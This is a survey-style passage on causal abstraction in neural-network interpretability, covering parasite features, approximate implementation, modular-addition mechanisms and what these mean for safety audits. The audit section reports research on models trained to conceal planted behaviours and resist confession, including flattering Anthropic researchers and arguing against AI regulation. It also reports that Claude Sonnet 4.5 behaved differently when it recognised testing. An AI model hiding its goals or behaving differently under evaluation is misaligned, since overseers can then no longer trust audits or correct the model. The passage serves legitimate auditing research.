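Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the construction in the theorem but still allows a simpler kind of false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an imaginary rule of grammar in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But a model's hidden state may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that changes the verb from singular to plural when the state is pushed along it. An alignment map can join the two, so that copying the value from a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model itself doesn't use one to control the other.

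Overwriting unused information normally has no effect, but here the map connects it to something that does have one.

Suppose a network that does addition has a number c in its hidden state that is 0.5 if the addition involves a carry and −0.5 if it doesn't, but later layers ignore c. Another number in the hidden state, s, is 0 for every prompt. Later layers add 10 to the answer if someone sets s above 1 and subtract 10 if someone sets it below −1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the network used c as its carry, copying c from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

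With a rotation, an interchange intervention on one coordinate measures the difference between the two prompts along one direction and moves the state along that same direction. The best compromise is halfway between c and s, which moves s by only 0.5, so the answer stays at 91. A general linear map can measure the difference in c and move s by four times that difference. This takes s to −4 and changes the answer to 81. The interventions on all other pairs of additions also match the algorithm, so the score is perfect even though the network never uses c.

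The trick works only if prompts of the same kind lie close together. If c varied by more than 0.25 among the additions with a carry, copying between two of them could move s by more than 1 and change an answer that should stay the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the gaps between the relevant groups of states are large enough compared with the spread within them, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

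They then looked for parasite features in real models, using Pythia-1b for the imaginary grammar rule and Llama 3.1 8B for the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such additions right. Their maps consisted of a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the coordinates. In both tasks, these maps had stronger effects across layers than rotations alone, and the effects were strong. The carry is the more serious case because a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed it as a variable that models might really use, whereas nobody would believe the grammar rule.

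To check whether the matches were parasitic, the researchers moved randomly chosen prompts to every part of the plane the map had found and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. In ordinary agreement, where a plural subject takes a plural verb, the prompts instead already lay in the region that produces their own output, as one would expect if the model uses the same information that separates them.

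The other check was to remove the plane from the hidden state. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. If the model relied on this plane for the carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. But the drop was slightly larger than in the random controls, and the paper acknowledges that language models can compensate for missing components. This check wasn't possible for the imaginary grammar rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

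The definition requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, a condition the paper defines only informally. It offers two signs that are usually sufficient. The properties may be unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along one direction may not change the point at which the other alters the output. Arithmetic relates a carry to a change of 10, so for addition the argument rests on the plane's geometry and the removal experiment. It has further support from the finding that the same kind of map could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which no sensible method of addition requires. Llama could still store a carry variable in a nonlinear form.

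Makelov and co-authors (2024) described illusions that combine a direction with no effect on the output and one that is normally inactive. Wu and co-authors replied that an intervention can still be faithful if it uses directions without effect. According to *Parasite Features*, these illusions are a special case of parasites, because a parasite's discriminative direction may serve some other purpose in the model, and its steering direction may be active in normal use.

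### Several algorithms for one network

Even without a false match, a test can leave more than one possible explanation of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and co-authors, makes this point about interpretability methods in general. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the paper found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

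Having several candidate algorithms is harmless if one is only a more detailed version of another. It is a problem if they are competing explanations, such as the two orders of addition, or if researchers want to know which part of a network to change. Parasite features can add candidates, but they are a separate problem, because even the only alignment for a given algorithm may be parasitic.

### What makes the claim informative

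If someone says that a network is an algorithm "at some level", we therefore learn only that the network solves the task and is large enough. Suppose a network computes the square roots of whole numbers, rounded to four digits, by taking logarithms. If it meets the theorem's conditions, it also implements Newton's method under some map. An informative claim has to name the algorithm and restrict the maps, just as a claim about a continuous flow has to specify how smooth the flow is.

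| Restriction on the map | Excludes the map in the theorem | Excludes parasite features | May wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is linear | yes | no | variables with a nonlinear code |
| It has a short description | yes, given enough test pairs | no | variables with a complicated code |
| A few training pairs are enough to find it | yes | not reliably | variables that are hard to locate |
| It works on new kinds of input | yes | not reliably | variables that the network uses only for a narrow range of inputs |

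The usual argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily use information that a linear readout can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, but they mention small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. A linear map can be enough even when a representation is curved. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents character counts along a curve, and a linear map can isolate the six dimensions that contain the curve.

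A linear map also isn't necessarily simple. Choosing a single direction in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state, which has 4,096 dimensions, means setting 4,095 independent numbers, enough to fit a small data set by chance. Description length measures this complexity by counting the bits needed to specify the map. At 16 bits per number, a direction takes about 65,000 bits, while a table of yes-or-no results for a million pairs can take a million. For a thousand pairs, though, the table would be shorter. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never agreed on how to settle it. A parasite feature needs only two directions, so it easily passes a test based on description length.

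Requiring that a map be learnable from few examples makes it harder for the map to supply the answers itself. The flexible maps for untrained Pythia models did well on new test sentences, as long as the names had appeared in the maps' training data. Any fixed limit on the number of examples would be a matter of judgment, so comparing how many the trained and untrained models need would be more informative. If a map needs 100 examples for the trained model and 10,000 for an untrained one, the trained model probably supplies much of the structure.

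Requiring a map to generalize to new kinds of input is the restriction most closely tied to explanation, and the Pythia maps failed when given new names. But a parasite feature can generalize too, because both of its directions are real. If Llama's hidden states separate additions with a carry from those without, they will probably also do so for additions that weren't used to fit the map. Researchers therefore also need to test what the network itself uses, for example by removing the proposed variable. They can also fit maps of the same kind to an absurd algorithm in which a carry adds 7 instead of 10. If the absurd algorithm scores nearly as high as the sensible one, the high score is weak evidence for either.

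## Exact and approximate implementation of an algorithm

Even with sensible restrictions on the alignment map, trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention. An interchange intervention accuracy of 90% might mean that the network carries out the algorithm imperfectly, or that it does something else that usually gives the same result.

### How far a network is from an algorithm

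Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replaced the exact match that causal abstraction requires with a distance. As before, L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ and ω translate states and interventions from one to the other. H is an approximate abstraction of L with error α if

distance(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))) ≤ α

for every input and every intervention i that the researcher allows. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

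Beckers et al. do not specify how to measure distance, because researchers care about different variables. The distance could be the difference between two sums for a network that adds numbers, while for a network that names animals, every wrong name might be equally distant from the right one.

The definition above uses the worst case, but the paper also gives versions that average over inputs or count how often the error exceeds a limit. Another version averages over the different ways to carry out the same high-level intervention. This average gives almost no weight to unlikely ways, such as setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Similarly, many hidden states may stand for "the carry is 1", including some that no input produces.

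The choice of error measure can change which of two networks better approximates an algorithm. Suppose one network that adds three digits is off by 1 in 10% of interventions, and another is off by 20 in 0.5% of them. Both have an average error of 0.1. The first has the smaller worst-case error, 1 instead of 20, but the second has the higher interchange intervention accuracy, 99.5% instead of 90%.

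*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) explains that interchange intervention accuracy is a measure of approximate abstraction. Because it is an average, it depends on which interventions one samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this choice explicit by drawing the two inputs and the set of variables to swap at random from stated distributions. Even a perfect score doesn't establish an exact abstraction, according to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), because intermediate variables may still have the wrong values. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that interchange interventions test only states that the network itself produces, so passing them is a weaker requirement than constructive abstraction.

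### What a score of 90% leaves open

Suppose a researcher swaps a variable between pairs of 1,000 inputs and 10% of the swaps fail. If each pair failed independently of the others, every input would be involved in some failures, and the largest set of inputs with no failures among them would contain only about 70. But 10% of the swaps would also fail if the algorithm lacked a case that covers 51 of the inputs and every swap involving one of those inputs failed. All swaps among the other 949 inputs would then succeed.

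A different algorithm can produce the same score. In the network that adds x, y and z, the claims that one part stores x + y and that it stores y + z give the same prediction whenever the base and source inputs differ only in y. If nine tenths of the test pairs are of this kind and the rest are random digits, the wrong claim scores about 91%.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for explaining such a score in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two symbols in the prompt. They deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. One location in layer 7 matched it with about 78% accuracy.

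That is close to the expected accuracy if the location stored only C. Each of the three comparisons is true half the time. When C is true in the source, the swap makes the network's answer true, which matches the algorithm's answer. When C is false in the source, the network's answer depends on "A and B" in the base, but the algorithm's depends on "A and B" in the source. Each of these is true a quarter of the time, so the two answers agree in 62.5% of these cases. The expected accuracy is therefore 50% plus half of 62.5%, or about 81%.

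Li and colleagues compared every pair of inputs and searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs could exchange the variable in both directions. In one group, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was C, while in the other it was true, so the answer was true whatever C was. Exchanges failed between inputs from different groups. A classifier could predict which group a new input belonged to, so the failures had a pattern. After adding "A and B" as a variable and repeating the procedure, they identified A as the next missing variable.

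The 78% therefore came from a missing variable, not from noise. But the researchers knew the correct formula, which made the groups easy to interpret. In a task without a known formula, a classifier might still separate the groups, but someone would have to work out what distinguishes them.

### A discrete answer from continuous scores

Modular addition shows how a network can give exact answers with approximate quantities. The sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. For example, 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 modulo 7 is 1.

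One way to calculate this is to place the numbers 0 to 6 at equal distances around a circle. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The circle removes the extra 7 without a separate step. A network can add angles by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This is why researchers call the method the Fourier multiplication algorithm, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score

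cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The frequency f is the number of times the numbers 0 to n − 1 go around the circle. The score is 1 for the correct answer and usually lower for the others. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

| Candidate c | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
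| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer beats 0 and 2 by only 0.38. Each frequency has different runners-up, so summing all three raises the margin to 3.5. After a softmax, the correct answer has a probability of 31% with one frequency and 85% with three.

The correct answer still ranks first as long as no score is off by more than half the margin, so errors can be as large as 0.19 with one frequency and 1.75 with three. If every score were off by 1, the three-frequency network would still answer every question correctly. It would be an exact implementation if the distance compares answers, and an approximate one with an error of 1 if the distance compares scores.

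### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Modular addition became a standard test case in 2023, when Neel Nanda and co-authors studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) recounts that Nanda's group found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights and activations of one-layer transformers. For each frequency, the network placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. Experiments that removed parts of the network supported this account.

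Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and co-authors found that other training settings led to a different mechanism. They called the method of adding angles the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the line through the center and this average identifies the sum, but the average's distance from the center depends on a − b. For example, modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. In a clock they produce the same point, while in a pizza their averages lie 1, 0.62 and 0.22 from the center. Zhong's group devised two measures to distinguish the mechanisms, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. The group also found both mechanisms within a single network.

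McCracken's group argues that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, one can find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

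This requires a modulus with suitable factors, but the networks learn something similar without them. For n = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, because adding 6 advances its phase by exactly 11 × 6/66 = 1 turn. For n = 67, adding 6 advances the phase by 66/67 of a turn, so the neuron's responses to 0, 6 and 12 are only similar. The neuron therefore favors an approximate set of candidates. Neurons with other frequencies favor other sets, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

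The number of frequencies this takes grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken and his co-authors prove that m random frequencies give a margin above δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. A single frequency would leave a margin of only about 0.006 for n = 59. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

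The account was tested on networks with one to four layers by replacing their neurons with fitted waves. In networks without attention, accuracy usually stayed at 100%. In transformers, the layers after the first needed a more complicated mixture of waves. This is good evidence that the networks rely on waves, since the replacement removes whatever else the neurons did. The result doesn't make the clock and pizza mechanisms the same, because the abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines the inputs a and b.

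The unifying claim still rules out a memorized table and predicts how the number of frequencies grows. But networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding of the numbers learn about n/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithmic estimate. McCracken's group found that adding either a trained embedding or another layer greatly reduces this number, but couldn't explain why.

Language models may not add in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

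### A faulty copy or an exact copy

Suppose a network correctly adds modulo 7 for 48 of the 49 pairs of numbers but answers 2 for 3 + 5. One can describe the network as a faulty copy of addition modulo 7, or as an exact copy of a messier algorithm with an exception for 3 + 5. Both descriptions imply the same 49 answers.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network strictly implements only an algorithm that matches it exactly, so this network implements the messy algorithm. But they see a reason to give priority to the simpler algorithm, even though it is less accurate. On many accounts, an internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose a network that compares objects treats two different objects as equal and therefore gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the pair. But under the messy algorithm, the variable is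 supposed to take this value for this pair, so the value is not an error. We can call it an error only if we give priority to the simpler algorithm.

They give two possible reasons for doing so. First, the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simple algorithm is an ideal the network moves towards. Second, simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do in new situations.

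We can measure simplicity in bits for the network that gets 3 + 5 wrong. Stating the exception takes about 8 bits, enough to identify one of 49 pairs and one of six wrong answers. A full table of answers takes about 138 bits. One exception therefore adds little to the rule, but a list of 17 exceptions is about as long as the table, so describing the network as a faulty adder is then no simpler than listing all its answers.

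Whether the network misrepresents the sum also depends on where the error arises. Suppose the network then adds a third number, and we copy its state for 3 + 5 (modulo 7) into a problem where the third number is 4. If the network has misrepresented the sum as 2, the answer will be 6. If the answer is 5, the state correctly stands for 1, and a later step caused the original error.

The mathematics of approximate abstraction doesn't favor either side. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each variable of an algorithm has its own group of network variables, one can always change the network's equations so that the algorithm fits exactly. The theorem doesn't limit the size of this change, so the resulting network may have little in common with the original.

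An inexact algorithm can't always be made exact without changing its variables. Suppose a network has three units in a chain, where the first determines the second and the second determines the third. If an algorithm groups the first and third units into one variable, P, and treats the second unit as another, Q, then changing P can change Q, and changing Q can change P. No algorithm without cycles can reproduce this with only P and Q. Making the description exact then requires splitting P, which also makes it more detailed.

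### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues propose a compromise in which one algorithm describes some inputs and another describes the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested which sums each layer contained. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. Between those layers, several partial sums matched imperfectly, and the sum of the first two numbers was among the best matches.

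They concluded that the network doesn't move between stages in sharp steps. But their proposal allows sharper steps than the averages suggest. If the network has added the first two numbers by layer 7 for some inputs but not until layer 9 for others, the average across inputs will change gradually even though each calculation has distinct steps.

A combined model assigns each input to one of several algorithms, which may include a trivial one that contains only the complete answer. Pîslar et al. call the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm the strength of the hypothesis, and measure its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. Because the trivial algorithm always fits, assigning more inputs to it can always increase faithfulness, but this lowers strength.

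In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single algorithm explained more than half the inputs with perfect accuracy, but one combination of algorithms explained 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy was lowered to 80%, every algorithm explained all the inputs, so combining them could not explain more.

These gains are hard to interpret because the method chooses inputs using the same interventions that determine the score. It also searched for variables in 256 dimensions, a large number for a task with 64 inputs. A combined model would be more convincing if it had a rule that assigns new inputs to algorithms before anyone tests them, because without one it can turn into a list of exceptions. The classifier that Li and colleagues used is a step toward such a rule.

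### What errors on new inputs can reveal

An apparent error may be the correct result of a different, equally simple algorithm. For example, one way to add modulo 7 is to divide the total by 7 and keep the remainder. Another is to subtract 7 once if the total is at least 7. The two methods agree on every pair of numbers from 0 to 6, because no total exceeds 12. But for 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, the first gives 1 and the second gives 8. If a network trained on pairs is right for totals up to 13 and consistently 7 too high for totals from 14 to 20, it is better described as subtracting 7 once than as adding modulo 7 with errors.

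Networks with ReLU activations are likely to have such limits. As the total grows, the remainder after division by 7 rises steadily and drops back to zero at every multiple of 7. A sum of two numbers requires one drop, while a sum of ten can reach 60 and requires eight. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that the number of changes in slope a ReLU network needs grows in proportion to the length of the sum. A single network with sine activations can be exact for sums of every length.

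Errors can also distinguish methods that share a range. Eight months after September is May. In base 10, 9 + 8 = 17, and subtracting 12 gives 5. Dropping the carry would give 7, or July. If the model instead adds on a circle with a frequency of 1, a small error would give April or June. Wrong answers that were mostly July would therefore favor base-10 addition with an unreliable carry. With other frequencies, the likely errors on a circle are not neighboring months, so researchers have to measure the frequencies before predicting which wrong months a circle would produce.

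In the most extreme case, a network makes no errors on familiar inputs but uses the wrong property. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image networks trained on handwritten digits whose ink color always matched their shape. With up to 60,000 training images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When an intervention changed a single variable, so that color and shape could disagree, the networks followed the color, and their answers differed from a shape reader's half the time. Describing them as shape readers with a 50% error rate would match this result, but describing them as color readers also predicts which answers are wrong. When one in ten training digits had the other color, that error rate fell to 3% as the amount of training data grew.

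Random errors should also shrink as the network gets larger, which helps identify them. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyzes idealized networks for modular addition whose neurons have random phases, and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width tends to infinity. Each neuron contributes a little to the margin and adds some noise. If its average contribution is a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise, 100 neurons give a margin of two standard deviations of the combined noise, and 2,500 give a margin of ten. A narrow network of this kind makes errors because it has too few neurons, so "faulty copy" is the better description. In contrast, widening a network that subtracts 7 only once would not fix its errors on totals above 13 unless the wider network also learned a different rule.

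For a network that only adds pairs modulo 7, there are no larger inputs to test. Researchers could instead continue training it on the 48 pairs other than 3 + 5, then check its answer for 3 + 5. If the answer changes from the incorrect 2 to the correct 1, the rule the network uses for the other pairs has replaced the exception, as one would expect if the simple algorithm is an ideal towards which the network moves. If the answer stays at 2 however long training continues, the messy algorithm, which includes the exception, predicts the network better.

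## What the choice of description changes for safety audits

A safety audit checks whether an AI model behaves dangerously or has aims its developers did not intend. Auditors mostly prompt the model and read its answers, but some also examine its internal workings. They want to predict what it will do on untested inputs, find rare conditions that change its behavior, limit how often it can fail, and know whether their findings will survive further training. What they can do toward each of these goals depends on whether they have an algorithmic or a refinement description.

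### Predicting behavior on untested inputs

An auditor with an algorithmic description can run the algorithm on a new input to predict the network's answer. If a network adds modulo 7 by subtracting 7 only once, the auditor can predict its wrong answers on totals of 14 or more without testing it. The prediction fails if the network follows another rule outside the range where researchers checked the algorithm. A refinement description supports a weaker prediction, that inputs with similar hidden states should get similar answers if later layers correct small errors. That prediction fails near a boundary between two answers.

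Small changes in wording can cross such boundaries. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

One experiment tested whether tools that read activations help to predict how a change to a prompt affects a model's behavior. A second language model received a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would alter a certain behavior. It could also use one of three tools that describe a hidden state in words or list its features, but none of them improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the changed part of the prompt and the behavior.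 But when the change did alter the behavior, the tool that writes free-form descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

A list of the concepts in a hidden state lacks the rules that produce the next state, so it is neither an algorithmic nor a refinement description. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal link may be recoverable only from the weights or from circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. They also allow that the link could be present in the activations but missed by current tools. They excluded interventions, which would come close to running the experiment that the tools were supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against interchange interventions.

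Circuits have problems too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were similar across examples of the same task. But with one of the two extraction methods, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less than a single method's circuits for two different tasks.

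These results mean that an auditor who bases predictions on an extracted circuit should test some of those predictions. The models may still contain algorithms, since a variable can be spread across many components.

### Finding rare conditions

Suppose a model gives honest feedback to everyone except the employees of one company, whose work it always praises. An algorithmic description would contain this exception as a branch, and an auditor could write a prompt to trigger it. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, but the description would show which conditions interact, so the auditor wouldn't have to try them all.

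The weakness of this approach is that researchers usually fit the description to ordinary inputs. If none of those inputs triggers the exception, the description won't include it. A parasite feature can cause the opposite mistake, making the description include a branch that the model never uses.

A refinement description has no branches to list, so an auditor could instead look for inputs on which the hidden state changes in an unusual way across layers, for example because the prediction changes unusually late. This would miss an exception that works through a small early change, and the layer where a change is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most effect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that in every pretrained model it examined, probes read a variable best several layers after the point where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The information also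 remained readable from other directions after the deletion.

To measure how well auditors find hidden behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to disclose it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. With the most effective tool, which used a helper model to write many texts for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%.

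Tools that read or change activations helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behavior from documents about it and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four points.

One of the planted behaviors was a rare condition much like the exception above: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No internal tool helped find it. When the investigator had the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Internal tools did better with a model that argued against AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed this behavior in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder (which splits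 a hidden state into features) in 8, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) in 14, and two of the prompting tools in 15 each.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that Samuel Marks and co-authors had planted. The teams had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. So internal tools can give an auditor useful hints, but these experiments don't test whether describing the network as a set of rules or as a process of refinement would give better ones.

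Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to read, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues. In the experiments by Karvonen's group, something in the prompt usually caused natural behaviors, whereas a planted behavior often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They matched the strength of each habit across training methods, but how easily internal tools found it still varied widely. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant data into the model's normal training, which is closer to how unwanted behavior would arise by accident.

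### Bounding the failure rate

An auditor can bound a failure rate without any description of the network. If 10 million randomly chosen requests produce no failure, the rate is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. But the bound holds only for future requests from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover requests chosen by an attacker.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied bounds on performance that follow from a model's weights. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get. With 50, 40, 40 and 40, almost all the attention goes to 50, but with 50, 49, 49 and 49, only about 53% does. The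 models thus use continuous weighting to carry out a discrete algorithm, "find the largest number and copy it".

A proof can use this explanation to avoid checking every input. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value. The table gives the averages over all the models.

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
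| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the rule that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the missing 30 points in the last row measure what the explanation leaves out. Using the explanation better recovers some of them. Without a technique that exploits how little some parts of the model vary, a proof of the same length guarantees only 34.9%. The guarantee was also higher for models that more closely fitted the simple account of attention, even when the proofs were equally long.

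These proofs combine the two kinds of description. The algorithm sorts millions of inputs into a manageable number of cases, and within each case, limits on continuous quantities ensure the smaller numbers can't outweigh the largest.

The main obstacle is that errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of three matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives a bound of the same kind for networks with many layers:

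error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a difference between two states. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a new error of 0.01. The total error stays below 0.02 if K is 0.5, but it can reach 0.32 if K is 1 and about 8,600 if K is 1.5.

A refinement description could therefore be most useful to an auditor here, because a proof that the layers shrink errors would give a guarantee that holds for any number of layers. The activation plateaus suggest that language models shrink some disturbances, but those experiments measured typical cases, and a proof must cover the worst case. Farid's measurements on Pythia are also discouraging, because the layers stretched small disturbances more as training went on.

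*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* replaces the handmade explanation with a crosscoder, which describes the activations of all layers with one shared set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this gave useful bounds for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model. The paper also describes 2025 work by Wu and co-authors on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

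*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations by accuracy and simplicity. An auditor could grade refinement and algorithmic descriptions alike by how strong a guarantee each provides for a given amount of computation.

### Findings after further training

Developers often continue to train a model after an audit. An auditor with an algorithmic description can repeat the interchange interventions on the new version to check each rule again. If the interventions fail, the algorithm may have changed, or its variables may only have moved to other directions in the hidden state. The auditor has to fit a new alignment map to find out which happened.

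With a refinement description, the natural test is to run both versions of the network on the same inputs and measure how far their hidden states drift apart at each layer. Something important can change even when the drift is small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds that activation vectors stay closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning, although individual features change. If the cosine between the old and new states is 0.99, the new state can contain a component in a new direction that is 14% as long as the old state, which may be enough to cross a boundary. A large drift can be harmless if later layers have adapted to it.

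Circuits can also become less reliable during training. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and fewer later on. A circuit from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about how the finished model works.

Some researchers compare versions of a model directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a shared set of features to compare a model before and after fine-tuning and see which concepts shift or appear. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) makes similar comparisons across pretraining and estimates when each feature starts or stops mattering for a task. An auditor could use such comparisons to decide which findings to retest first.

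### How complete an explanation has to be

Suppose a description correctly predicts a model's behavior on 99% of 10 million requests. That leaves 100,000 requests unexplained, and the percentage doesn't show which ones. If the model does something dangerous on 100 of the 10 million, all 100 could be among them. Even at 99.99%, 1,000 requests remain unexplained, and these could still include all 100 dangerous ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a quantitative definition of understanding "most" of a model's behavior as future work.

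A description is much more useful if auditors can recognize the requests it doesn't cover. An auditor would have to test about 300,000 requests chosen at random from the 10 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 dangerous cases. If all the dangerous cases are among the 100,000 unexplained requests, and the auditor can identify those requests, about 3,000 tests chosen at random from them are enough. The same problem arises for refinement, because an auditor can't tell from an average error which requests have the large errors.

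Some researchers think audits don't need a complete explanation of the model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behavior, because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the hidden states, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and the researchers understood little else about how the model worked. The DeepMind team considers near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" and wants to judge methods by their success on practical tasks. It also asks what a low but nonzero approximation error means in practice.

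Neel Nanda, who leads the team, took a similar position in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. According to the summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Nanda also said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

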